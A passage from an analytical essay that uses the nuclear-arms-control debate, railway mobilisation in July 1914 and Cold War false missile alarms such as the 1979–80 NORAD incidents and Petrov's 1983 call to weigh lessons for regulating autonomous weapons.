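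Some of this criticism is weaker for autonomous weapons. A loitering munition is not a general-purpose technology, so a government can ban it without banning phones. But its camera, motors and chips are ordinary goods, so they are still hard to control. Some of the works Hatz reviewed propose controlling the advanced chips used to develop the most powerful AI, roughly as governments control uranium, but a drone that only has to recognise a truck can use a much cheaper chip.

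Hatz's main finding is that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives analysts concepts, such as deterrence, for describing exactly how two situations differ. It can serve as a warning against copying something that failed, or that worked only because of uranium. It can also make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing control of atomic energy to an international body. On this view, Ford is also using the nuclear analogy, as a warning.

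The finding is reasonable, but Hatz's selection rules favoured it. Writers who think nuclear history has nothing to teach would rarely produce a work that qualified. The review shows how researchers use the comparison, but it does not show that the comparison leads to good policy. Hatz also left out works that argue for extending existing treaties or law to AI-enabled weapons, so much of the debate about autonomous weapons falls outside the 43 works she reviewed.

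### Which inferences survive

Matthijs Maas took a middle position in a 2019 article on arms control for military AI, accepting that military AI differs from nuclear weapons in key ways but drawing three lessons from nuclear history. The first is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them. The second is that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. The third is that many military uses of AI will remain prone to what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, which are failures to be expected in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly.

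None of these lessons depends on rare materials or enormous explosions, so they apply to autonomous weapons better than a copy of the nuclear inspectorate would. The lesson about accidents is awkward for campaigners, because Maas concludes that promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. If a system fails because its parts interact too quickly to follow, a person at the console may not be able to prevent the failure. The lesson about norms needs more caution, because a norm about drones would have to restrain thousands of officers in the middle of a battle, whereas the norm against using nuclear weapons has to restrain a few heads of state.

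Russell's inference holds only for small, pilotless drones deployed in very large numbers to hunt people. It gives no reason to ban the Phalanx or the Harpy. Governments that took it seriously could ban these drones without first deciding what counts as autonomy in a sea mine. That would avoid much of Ford's difficulty with definitions, but not his difficulty with inspection.

The reasoning about nuclear crises also applies to autonomous weapons, because it rests on fear and shortage of time. But the Cold War is no reason to expect autonomous weapons to make governments careful. People often credit the terror of nuclear weapons with that effect, whereas a government can lose a thousand drones in an afternoon and still be ready to send more.

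The historians in Hatz's review found that governments seriously discussed giving up control of the bomb between 1944 and 1951, but the main plan failed. Hatz also cites the RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues, who argue that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a shared interest in keeping others out. This history supports the Vienna organisers' view that opportunities like the "Oppenheimer moment" are short. It also suggests that governments may not get a second opportunity with autonomous weapons, since these may never frighten the major powers in the same way.

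## Whether railway timetables forced Europe into war in 1914

The idea that military machinery can drag governments into war is older than the atomic bomb, and its best-known version is about railways. In *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, Derrick quotes the British historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". Taylor pointed out that only railways could assemble the great powers' conscript armies of millions, and that nobody could improvise the timetables. Once the first trains left, the rest had to follow, or the plan would fail while the enemy's went ahead.

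If Taylor was right, railway timetables forced Europe into war in 1914, much as people fear automated weapons could, even though armies then mobilized only as fast as steam trains could carry them.

### How an army went to war by train

The armies of 1914 kept only some of their soldiers on active duty in peacetime. To mobilise, a government called up its reservists, civilians who had already done military service, then equipped them and sent them to the frontier. According to Van Evera's lecture notes, *The Origins of the First World War, Part I*, mobilisation made the French and Russian armies about 2.5 times as large, and the German and Austrian armies about 2.8 times as large.

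Planners fixed the details years ahead. Each unit had to be ready at a set hour and day to board a particular train to a particular place, according to The National Archives' *Timetable mobilisation*. A single German corps of tens of thousands of men needed 280 trains, according to the popular history site HistoryNet. By 1914 a double-track line could carry 60 trains a day, compared with 12 in 1870. One line could therefore move a corps in just under five days, a task that would have taken more than three weeks in 1870.

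Germany relied on this speed most, because it expected to fight France in the west and Russia in the east. Russia had more men but needed longer to assemble them. The plan named after Alfred von Schlieffen, a former chief of the general staff, sent seven of Germany's eight armies against France, mostly through neutral Belgium. After beating France, they would travel east by rail to fight the Russians. Each day that Russia mobilized before Germany did left Germany less time to defeat France.

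Other countries could in principle mobilise and then wait at the frontier, but the German plan went straight from mobilisation to attack. It required troops to seize Liège, a Belgian fortress city on a vital railway junction, before the Belgians could man its defences or blow up the bridges and tunnels.

### The fear of losing a day

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera thinks the trains mattered less than what people believed about war. His *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984) argues that Europe's generals and many of its civilians thought that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short. In fact, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defender.

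Ferdinand Foch, a French officer who later became a marshal, argued that better guns helped the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everybody fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everybody fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and the attackers have to cross open ground while the defenders shoot from trenches.

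The less a government trusts its defences, the more it fears letting an enemy mobilise first. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, told his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed in answering a German mobilisation. In the earlier example, Westland struck first once it put the chance of an attack above 60%. If its generals wrongly persuade it that being attacked first would mean a loss of 150 instead of 100, that threshold falls to 40%, even though nobody's weapons have changed.

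The fear also depended on secrecy. Russian officers remembered 1912, when Austria had mobilised on their border without their noticing. In 1914 French and Russian leaders thought that Germany could do the same, and the Russians hoped to do it themselves. But Van Evera estimates that rivals detected signs of most secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two. A country could therefore gain at most two to four days by acting first.

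Much of Van Evera's evidence consists of generals telling governments to hurry, and generals had reason to exaggerate. They did not always agree, either. The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, seems to have thought at one point that Germany could start mobilizing two or three days after Russia and still finish first. Nor was the German high command sure of a quick victory. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, Trachtenberg cites research showing that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had predicted in 1905 that a war with France alone would exhaust Germany even if it won. Van Evera concludes only that the war was pre-emptive "in some modest measure", which is more cautious than Reiter, who counts it among his three pre-emptive wars.

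### From 28 July to 4 August

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb nationalist killed the heir to the Austrian throne. Germany promised to support Austria in a war against Serbia, even if Russia intervened. On 23 July Austria gave Serbia two days to accept a list of demands, and Serbia accepted most of them. Russia and France began preliminary military measures on 25 July. Russia tried to hide its measures, but Berlin received the first reports of them the next day.

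On 28 July Kaiser Wilhelm II read Serbia's reply, which his officials had not shown him for several days, and wrote that it removed every cause for war. He wanted Austria to occupy Belgrade, the Serbian capital, and stop there. His chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, waited half a day, then sent Vienna a vague version of this proposal that left out how strongly the Kaiser wanted the crisis to end. Austria declared war on Serbia the same day. Germany had urged it to do so to prevent mediation. The Austrian army would not be ready to attack until 12 August, so the railway timetables left two weeks for talks, which Germany and Austria chose not to use.

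On 29 July Austria shelled Belgrade, and Russia ordered a partial mobilisation, against Austria only. Tsar Nicholas II and his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, had agreed to this in principle days earlier, when the chief of staff failed to tell them that the army had no plan for it. The generals now warned that an improvised partial mobilisation would disrupt the timetables and make it harder to mobilise against Germany later. Sazonov may also have been relying on the German foreign secretary's assurance two days before that Germany would tolerate a partial mobilisation. The foreign secretary now told the Russians that it would force Germany to mobilise too. That evening Berlin received a warning that Britain would probably join a European war.

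At about three in the morning on 30 July, Bethmann changed course and pressed Austria to stop in Belgrade and negotiate. Ten hours later Moltke walked uninvited into a meeting and demanded an end to the peace effort, citing Russian and French preparations. He soon got a commitment to decide on mobilisation by noon the next day. He did not yet know that Russia would mobilise fully, which its leaders decided to do at about 4 p.m. They thought war was inevitable, had false reports that Germany was already mobilising, and hoped to keep their own order secret.

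The secret lasted until the next morning, 31 July, when red posters calling up reservists appeared in St Petersburg. The German ambassador took one into the Russian foreign ministry, where it caused amazement. Berlin had reliable confirmation by 11:45 a.m. and ordered its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m. Bethmann learned only that day that his army's plan began with a surprise attack on Liège. The same day, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, offered to put pressure on France and Russia if Germany made a reasonable proposal, and to stand aside if they rejected it. The Italian historian Luigi Albertini thought the offer would have been decisive six or seven days earlier.

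Germany and France both ordered full mobilisation on 1 August. Germany declared war on Russia, and its troops entered Luxembourg. By 2 August troop trains had replaced the international expresses. On 3 August Germany declared war on France, while Moltke still hoped that Belgium would let his armies through once it saw how serious the situation was. The British government did not firmly decide to fight until that day. On 4 August German troops invaded Belgium, and Britain entered the war.

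### The Kaiser's question

On the afternoon of 1 August, just after the Kaiser had signed the mobilisation order, a telegram arrived from his ambassador in London reporting that Britain would guarantee French neutrality. Delighted, the Kaiser called Moltke back and told him to march the whole army east, against Russia alone.

"Your Majesty, it cannot be done," Moltke replied. He said that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions, and the Kaiser would get a disorganised mob without supplies if he tried. The arrangements had taken a year to complete and could not be altered. The Kaiser answered that Moltke's uncle, who had beaten France in 1870 with the help of the railways, would have given a different answer.

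Moltke had not consulted General Hermann von Staab, who ran the general staff's railway department in 1914, and Staab learned of this exchange only after the war. HistoryNet reports that he took it as an insult to his department and wrote a book in 1925 to show that he could have moved four armies, about a million men, to the east in ten days. The department practiced rerouting trains every year, and the army had also drawn up a plan for an attack in the east.

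Staab was defending his reputation eleven years later, with a plan that nobody could test. His plan also covered only four armies, half of the force the Kaiser wanted to send. But other writers share his doubts about Moltke. Van Evera notes that many of them think German soldiers exaggerated the difficulty of turning east.

Moltke also feared that if the army went east and France attacked anyway, western Germany would be almost undefended. This objection had little to do with trains, and it was serious because the telegram was wrong and Grey had not made the promise it reported. But it was a judgement about risk that the Kaiser, as head of state, could have made himself, and Moltke took that decision away from him by presenting it as a fact about railways.

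Something similar had happened in Russia, where Van Evera suspects that officers had avoided planning a partial mobilisation because they thought it dangerous and feared that civilians might order one. When the civilians did, the officers could truthfully say that no plan existed. In both capitals, leaders were constrained partly by what their officers told them was possible, and they had no quick way to check it.

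The episode still supports Taylor less than people often suppose, because the Kaiser had already decided on war with Russia and was asking where to fight. A different answer might have kept the war out of France and Belgium, at least for a while, but it would not have prevented war with Russia.

### Governments that knew the danger

Taylor assumes that diplomacy was moving towards a settlement until railway mobilisation cut it short. Trachtenberg grants that this is largely correct about the last two days, because Russia's general mobilisation ended talks that might have succeeded. But he objects that the talks had become serious only because of the danger of war. Bethmann began pressing Austria to compromise after learning that Russia had mobilised against it. Military preparations gave a country's rivals a reason to compromise by showing that it was not bluffing, but they also convinced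 those rivals that war was coming and that they should start it while they could still win.

Trachtenberg also thinks the Russians understood what they were risking, because they would have had no need to hide the measures of 25 July if those measures had been harmless. The Russian general in charge of mobilisation later wrote that war was already settled after the government's decisions of 24 July, though Trachtenberg considers this too extreme.

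Other historians attribute the war mainly to choices made in Berlin. In the same forum, Copeland calls the order of the mobilisations a distraction because, he argues, Germany wanted a war before Russia grew too strong. According to 1914-1918-online, the French historian Pierre Renouvin blamed German and Austrian leaders' willingness to risk war more than he blamed Russia's mobilisation. Albertini came closer to Taylor, giving final responsibility to the German planners whose scheme turned mobilisation into war. But he also blamed politicians in Berlin and Vienna who hoped for a small war and accepted the risk of a large one.

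The strongest evidence against Taylor is that governments accepted military delays when they had a political reason to. On 30 July German leaders put off mobilising for a day, hoping that Russia would go first and take the blame. The war ministry was furious but was overruled. France held its troops back from the border for a similar reason, even though Joffre was calculating how many miles of ground delay would lose. Leaders who could depart from the timetable to look innocent could presumably also have done so to keep talking.

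Gavin (2017), in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, lists several crises in the decade before 1914, over Morocco, Bosnia and the Balkans, that diplomats settled without a general war. The railways and the offensive plans existed then too, so they cannot alone explain why 1914 ended differently. Taylor's defenders could reply that Germany never mobilised in those crises, so the most dangerous mobilisation plan had not been tested.

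### From railways to software

The historian Francis Gavin wrote his chapter to find out whether the railways of 1914 can teach anything about cyber weapons. He finds four similarities. Both technologies are useful in war mainly because they make other forces more effective, since neither a train nor a computer program can occupy a country. Both developed in civilian life, and a government that restricted them too tightly would damage its economy. Both tied countries more closely together, which created wealth but also new weaknesses. Both also sped up events, so institutions used to a slower pace had to decide faster.

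The differences are at least as important. Anyone could count a rival's railway lines, and a mobilisation was obvious once it was under way. Cyber weapons are easy to hide and hard to measure, and the victim may never learn who used them. Software can also change during a battle, whereas railway schedules were rigid. Railway mobilisation took place in a world of strong states, but small groups can use cyber weapons. Gavin calls the analogy "at best, an imperfect fit".

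Autonomous weapons fall somewhere between the two. A satellite may be able to photograph a drone base, but it cannot show what the drones' software will do. In 1914 a secret order became known within a day because reservists had to be called up by poster. A government could switch its drones to automatic attack without any public notice. That might be safer, because rivals would see no step to respond to, or more dangerous, because they might assume the drones were already set to attack automatically.

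Taylor's rigid timetable is the weakest part of the analogy, since operators can often change a program much faster than a railway plan. Moltke's conversation with the Kaiser is a closer parallel. Few heads of state could judge for themselves whether a swarm can be recalled, so they would have to trust someone else's answer. Gavin thinks Europe in 1914 lacked places for rivals to talk, for allies to coordinate, and for civilians and soldiers to share their plans. A body where civilians and soldiers shared plans might have told Bethmann about Liège before the final day of peace.

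### How much 1914 can prove

Gavin concludes that political rivalries, not railways, caused the war, although governments were more willing to risk it because they hoped it would be short and decisive. Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, similarly thinks that the railway rivalry between France and Germany accelerated their competition without leading directly to war.

This seems right for most of July. Railways made a few days' lead valuable, and exaggerated faith in attack made it seem far more valuable than it was. That shortened the time for diplomacy and made waiting riskier. But governments chose to back Austria, reject mediation and mobilise in secret, and they knew each step might bring a general war. Taylor's account fits the period after Russia's general mobilisation much better. By then the German plan left almost no time for talks, and the chancellor had only just learned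 why. Even so, people had written that plan and could have written a different one. The writer Paul Ham compares sending the first train to pressing the nuclear button in *War by train timetable*, but he adds that stopping the trains was still technically possible.

New evidence could change this judgement, especially a full record of what the Russian generals told Sazonov and the Tsar on 24 and 25 July. Van Evera thinks the two men did not yet realise that mobilisation would mean war, while Trachtenberg thinks everyone understood how quickly matters could escalate. If Van Evera is right, the Russian leaders started a process they did not understand, which strengthens the case for blaming the mobilisation system. Working papers from Staab's department could show whether the lines to the east could have carried his million men, and how up to date the eastern plan was. Proof that Bethmann would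 have accepted a Serbia that survived but suppressed its violent nationalists would count against the view that Germany simply wanted a war.

A broader test would compare 1914 with crises in which armies mobilised and then stood down. One example is 1912, when Austria secretly mobilised on the Russian border but the great powers did not fight each other.

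## What stopped the false nuclear alarms and near misses of the Cold War

From about 1960 American and Soviet leaders had at most half an hour to find out whether missiles were on their way, whereas governments in July 1914 had days to find out whether a rival was mobilising. Cold War leaders depended on radars, satellites and computers, which produced false alarms almost from the start. None led to a launch, which some people credit to good safeguards and others to luck. To judge between these explanations, it helps to know whether each alarm ended because of somebody's doubt, a second sensor, a procedure, or the state of relations between Washington and Moscow.

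### Seven conferences a day

The best public count of alarms comes from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Hart and Goldwater, two American senators who investigated a pair of the alarms in 1980. They explained that American satellites looked for the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, while radars on the ground tracked the missile itself. Something that caused a false satellite reading would therefore probably not cause a false radar reading. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in Colorado, combined the data and sent its analysis to three other command posts. One belonged to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The others were a post in the Pentagon and a reserve post in Maryland.

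When something suspicious appeared, duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If the threat might be real, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president.

Between January 1979 and June 1980 the officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, a total of about seven a day. Four events led to a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

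Most of these alarms came from sensors detecting something real, such as a Soviet test launch or a natural source of heat, rather than from malfunctions, and officers had to work out what it was. They got a lot of practice, but the frequency of the alarms was also dangerous. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained in 1979 of "complacency" about false alerts, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In *False Missile Alert* (1980), a U.S. Defense Department memo to President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

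Five cases come up most often in the argument about safeguards and luck. The last column of the table is a judgement, and the evidence is thin for Thule.

| Alarm | Cause | What the system reported | How long it lasted | What did most to end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, Greenland, 5 October 1960 | Echoes from the rising moon | A massive missile attack | Unclear | Missing details in the radar data, perhaps helped by politics |
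| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | Test data on the live display | A mass attack, including over 200 submarine missiles | Under 6 minutes | Satellites and radars that detected nothing |
| NORAD, 3 and 6 June 1980 | A faulty chip | Numbers that jumped between 2 and 2,020 missiles | 33 and 17 minutes | Satellites and radars again, and figures that made no sense |
| Soviet satellites, 26 September 1983 | Sunlight reflected off high clouds | Five missiles from the United States | About 23 minutes until the duty officer could be sure | The duty officer's doubt |
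| Russian radar, 25 January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket | A possible submarine missile | At most the rocket's flight of about 24 minutes | Tracking, which showed it was not heading for Russia |

### What the other sensors showed

The Thule radar had been in service for five days when its pulses passed over the Soviet Union, bounced off the moon and came back 2.6 seconds later. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, they looked on the screens just like echoes from much nearer missiles. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that NORAD received the warning with a stated certainty of 99.9%, and that accounts differ on whether the officers calmly checked the system or came close to panic.

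*That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, from Today I Found Out, a website that collects popular stories, tells the most popular version. In it, Air Marshal Roy Slemon of NORAD asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon reasoned that Moscow would not attack a country while its own leader was there. The system had also not predicted where any of the supposed missiles would land, which was another reason to doubt the alarm. Engineers fixed the fault within weeks. Wright points out that nobody had thought of the moon when designing the radar, so the fault came to light only in use.

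On 3 October 1979, the lack of confirmation from a second radar helped keep a false alarm from going higher up the chain of command. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined a conference call at four in the morning. One of three radars on the West Coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The Pentagon duty officer should technically have brought Brzezinski and the defence secretary into the call, but he held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) called it chilling to hear NORAD repeat its confidence while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

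The alarm of 9 November 1979 was harder to dismiss because it looked like a real attack. Software that simulated a Soviet strike had somehow fed its data into NORAD's live display, which passed it to the other command posts. But Brown's report to Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), says officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within a minute. Satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. The officers ruled the attack false in under six minutes.

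By then ten fighters had taken off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had taken off without him. Accounts differ about the nuclear forces. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) says that bombers and missiles went on full alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing to launch. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing in secret within two weeks of the event. Brown and the later accounts could both be partly right if crews received a preliminary warning and the official alert level stayed the same.

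The best-known story about that night comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who had worked on Carter's national security staff. By his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The story is second-hand, but in it, too, the other sensors exposed the false alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough for officers to be sceptical from the start.

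In June 1980, by contrast, the officers saw evidence of an attack that looked absurd. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the alarm minute by minute in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes into the alarm the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards it showed 220 that had supposedly landed already. Officers there had reason to doubt this, since the Pentagon was undamaged.

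Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and displays at different posts showed different attacks. But the alarm lasted 33 minutes. After 24 minutes, the Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the rules, though, such a conference also triggered other preparations, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off and stayed up for several hours. Podvig thinks the senators' explanation is far too generous.

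Three days later NORAD returned its equipment to the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and the false missile warnings appeared again. Strategic Air Command started its engines again and kept its crews on alert for 13 minutes after the telephone conference ended, although everyone knew by then that the system was faulty.

### Five missiles and a research rocket

Stanislav Petrov was on duty near Moscow when Soviet satellites reported five missiles coming from the United States. Gizmodo explains that the satellite, the sun and the American missile fields had lined up so that sunlight reflected off high clouds looked like a missile in flight. Relations between the two countries were terrible, and the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*.

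Petrov expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and neither a telescope nor a radar confirmed the five that the computer reported. He also had unusually good reason to distrust the computer. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time improving the warning system's software, and the system had entered service the year before without being fully ready. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, but he could be certain only about 23 minutes later, when no missiles had landed.

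Human doubt mattered more in Petrov's case than in any of the American alarms, but he probably wasn't the last obstacle to a nuclear war. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs what would have happened next. The alarm would have gone to the General Staff, whose duty officer would have set up a call with the leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could have sent a "preliminary command", which only made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch. They had little reason to hurry, because they expected enough missiles to survive an attack. Perimeter, the partly automated backup, also waited for explosions.

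Bruce Blair, the American expert who publicised Perimeter, thought that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated if their officers had reported an attack. Podvig's account of the procedure is more detailed, but it rests largely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because almost no documents about Soviet alarms are available. It also describes what leaders were supposed to do. In a frightening autumn, a confirmed alarm could still have led them to send the preliminary command, bringing their forces a step closer to firing.

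The 1995 alarm came after the Cold War, when relations were good. Norwegian and American scientists had launched a rocket to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators thought it looked like a missile from a submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. According to Podvig, the briefcase sends the preliminary command, not an order to fire. The operators kept tracking the rocket until they could see that it was not heading for Russia. Gizmodo reports that several American security officials still wonder whether the alarm would have ended the same way during a political crisis.

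### How much an alarm should worry anyone

Even an accurate sensor can give mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. As an invented example, suppose that a sensor catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 such days, there would be about one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly catch, and about 100 false alarms. An alarm would therefore have only about a 1% chance of being real.

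Now suppose that there is a crisis in which the chance of attack on a given day is 1 in 100. In 10,000 such days there would be 100 attacks, of which the sensor would catch 99, and about ten false alarms. The same alarm would now mean about a 91% chance of a real attack, although nothing about the sensor has changed. Both results come from Bayes' theorem:

*chance that an alarm is real = (chance of attack × 0.99) ÷ (chance of attack × 0.99 + chance of no attack × 0.001)*

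The political mood therefore isn't a distraction from the technical evidence. Khrushchev's presence in New York, if anyone really asked about it, was a sound reason to think an attack less likely. But the same reasoning would push an officer towards believing a false alarm in a crisis, and a second sensor then becomes much more valuable. If it is as good as the first and its errors are independent, the chance of a real attack works out as follows:

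| | Ordinary day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, which raises an alarm | 1% | 91% |
| Two sensors, and both raise an alarm | 91% | 99.99% |
| Two sensors, and only one raises an alarm | 0.01% | 9% |

The bottom row is closest to what American officers faced in 1979 and 1980. In a crisis, if the second sensor detected nothing, the chance of a real attack would fall from 91% to 9%. But a president told there was still a 9% chance that missiles were about to land might not be reassured.

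As with Lowther and McGiffin's algorithms, checking one sensor against another works only if they make different mistakes, and even a small overlap makes their agreement much weaker evidence of an attack. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms had a cause that also set off the second, alarms from both on an ordinary day would mean about a 9% chance of attack instead of 91%. In June 1980, displays at three command posts showed false missiles. An officer could have taken this for confirmation, but all three displays got their data from the same faulty equipment at NORAD. The satellites and radars were a useful check because their data also reached the command posts by other routes.

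Forden and colleagues were alarmed in 2000 that Russia's radars and satellites were breaking down, because a country that has lost its satellites may have nothing to check a radar alarm against.

### When people were the hazard

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the chance of an attack was high, and two of the most dangerous incidents had little to do with computers.

On 27 October American destroyers near Cuba dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. Washington had told Moscow that it would use such charges as a signal, but the message apparently never reached the submarine. The crew were exhausted, overheated and out of contact with Moscow, and some thought that war might have begun. The Americans didn't know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew needed permission from Moscow to fire it, but Podvig explains that the Soviet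 navy handed nuclear weapons over to a ship's crew when it deployed them, and that the weapons did not yet have electronic locks to enforce that rule.

In the best-known account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer of the submarine group, calmed him down. Survivors disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing and whether the submarine was still underwater at the time. If the usual account is right, a second person's doubt prevented the attack, but Arkhipov could just as easily have been on one of the other submarines.

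The same day, an American U-2 pilot, Charles Maultsby, got lost on a flight to the North Pole because the northern lights hid the stars he was steering by. He strayed over the Soviet Far East, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept him. American fighters, armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the crisis, took off from Alaska to protect him. The Soviet fighters couldn't reach his altitude, and he glided home after running out of fuel. Khrushchev complained to President Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Safeguards did little to prevent a clash, and the alert meant to deter a Soviet attack had put nuclear weapons under the control of individual pilots.

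It is much less clear how close the superpowers came to war in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet leaders may have thought the exercise was cover for a real attack. A secret American review concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The National Security Agency, quoted by the National Security Archive, called the war scare "the most dangerous Soviet-American confrontation since the Cuban Missile Crisis."

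Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior Soviet figures feared a Western first strike in 1983, but only "to varying degrees". Moscow was using a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American surprise attack from military, political and economic indicators, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. The agents who collected such indicators had orders to look for preparations for war, so they were likely to report some.

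Sceptics include the American intelligence analysts who concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles has since argued that Soviet commanders knew Able Archer was an exercise. The available documents are better evidence of a general Soviet fear of surprise attack than of anyone in Moscow coming close to ordering a strike that week. If the danger was real, the decision not to raise the American alert level helped contain it. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer in Germany, saw signs that some Soviet forces had gone on alert and advised against raising the American level in response. The 1990 review concluded that he was right, but that he had not known enough to be sure.

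### Normal accidents or working safeguards

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied Charles Perrow's idea of normal accidents to nuclear weapons. The idea implies that serious failures will happen however carefully people run the system. Sagan also argued that safeguards can create new ways to fail, and that organisations learn little from near misses because they prefer to blame a faulty part or a person.

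The 1980 false alarm caused by a faulty chip fits his argument well. NORAD constantly sent a test message to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The message used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. When the 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos, the test message became an attack warning. Without the test message, which was meant as a safeguard, there would have been nothing for the fault to corrupt. NORAD also had no display showing what it was sending, so its officers could not see the false missiles that everyone else was asking about.

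Sagan's point about learning also has some support. On 28 October 1962 an American radar station reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Its operators had been running a test tape when a satellite came over the horizon, and they realised the mistake only when no explosion occurred. In 1979, test data again appeared as a real attack. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of money, and it got one only after the alarms. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that months of work had failed to reproduce the 1979 fault, and he could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

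Officials were more optimistic. Hart and Goldwater wrote that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people had recognised the machine's error and prevented any irrevocable reaction. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter he was confident that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. The facts partly support them. Bomber crews who started their engines could not have gone on to attack without further orders from senior leaders. Even the 1962 radar report, which came during the Cuban Missile Crisis, did not lead to retaliation.

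False alarms may be unavoidable, as Sagan says, and officers may still catch nearly all of them. The two sides disagree about the rare alarm that gets through several checks at once. Sagan pointed out that officers in 1979 or 1980 might have been jumpier if relations had been worse, or if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles at the same moment. The checks would then have weakened together, as two sensors with a shared fault do. Brown's claim that people would catch every false alert went well beyond his evidence, a few alarms in a period without a military confrontation between the superpowers.

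### Learning from alarms that ended well

No false alarm has ever led to a nuclear war, so we can study only the alarms that didn't, which makes the safeguards look better than they may have been. Suppose there were ten serious alarms, each with a 10% chance of ending in war. The chance of surviving all ten would be about 35%. If each had only a 1% chance, it would be about 90%. A clean record therefore favors the 1% figure over the 10% figure by a factor of only about 2.6. Even that overstates the evidence, because a full nuclear war might have left few historians to record it.

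The list of alarms is also incomplete, which makes the system look safer than it was. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation suggests that many mishaps probably remain unknown because people wanted to avoid blame or protect their unit's reputation. But people retell the story of Petrov far more often than they mention the thousands of conferences at which an officer correctly identified a test launch. This may make the system look more dangerous than it was, though nobody knows how far that offsets the effect of the missing mishaps.

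The cases are better evidence of how people catch errors than of how often they would miss them. Petrov had more than 20 minutes before the missiles would have landed, and Odom had four or five. Neither would have had time to doubt the warning if he had needed to respond within seconds.

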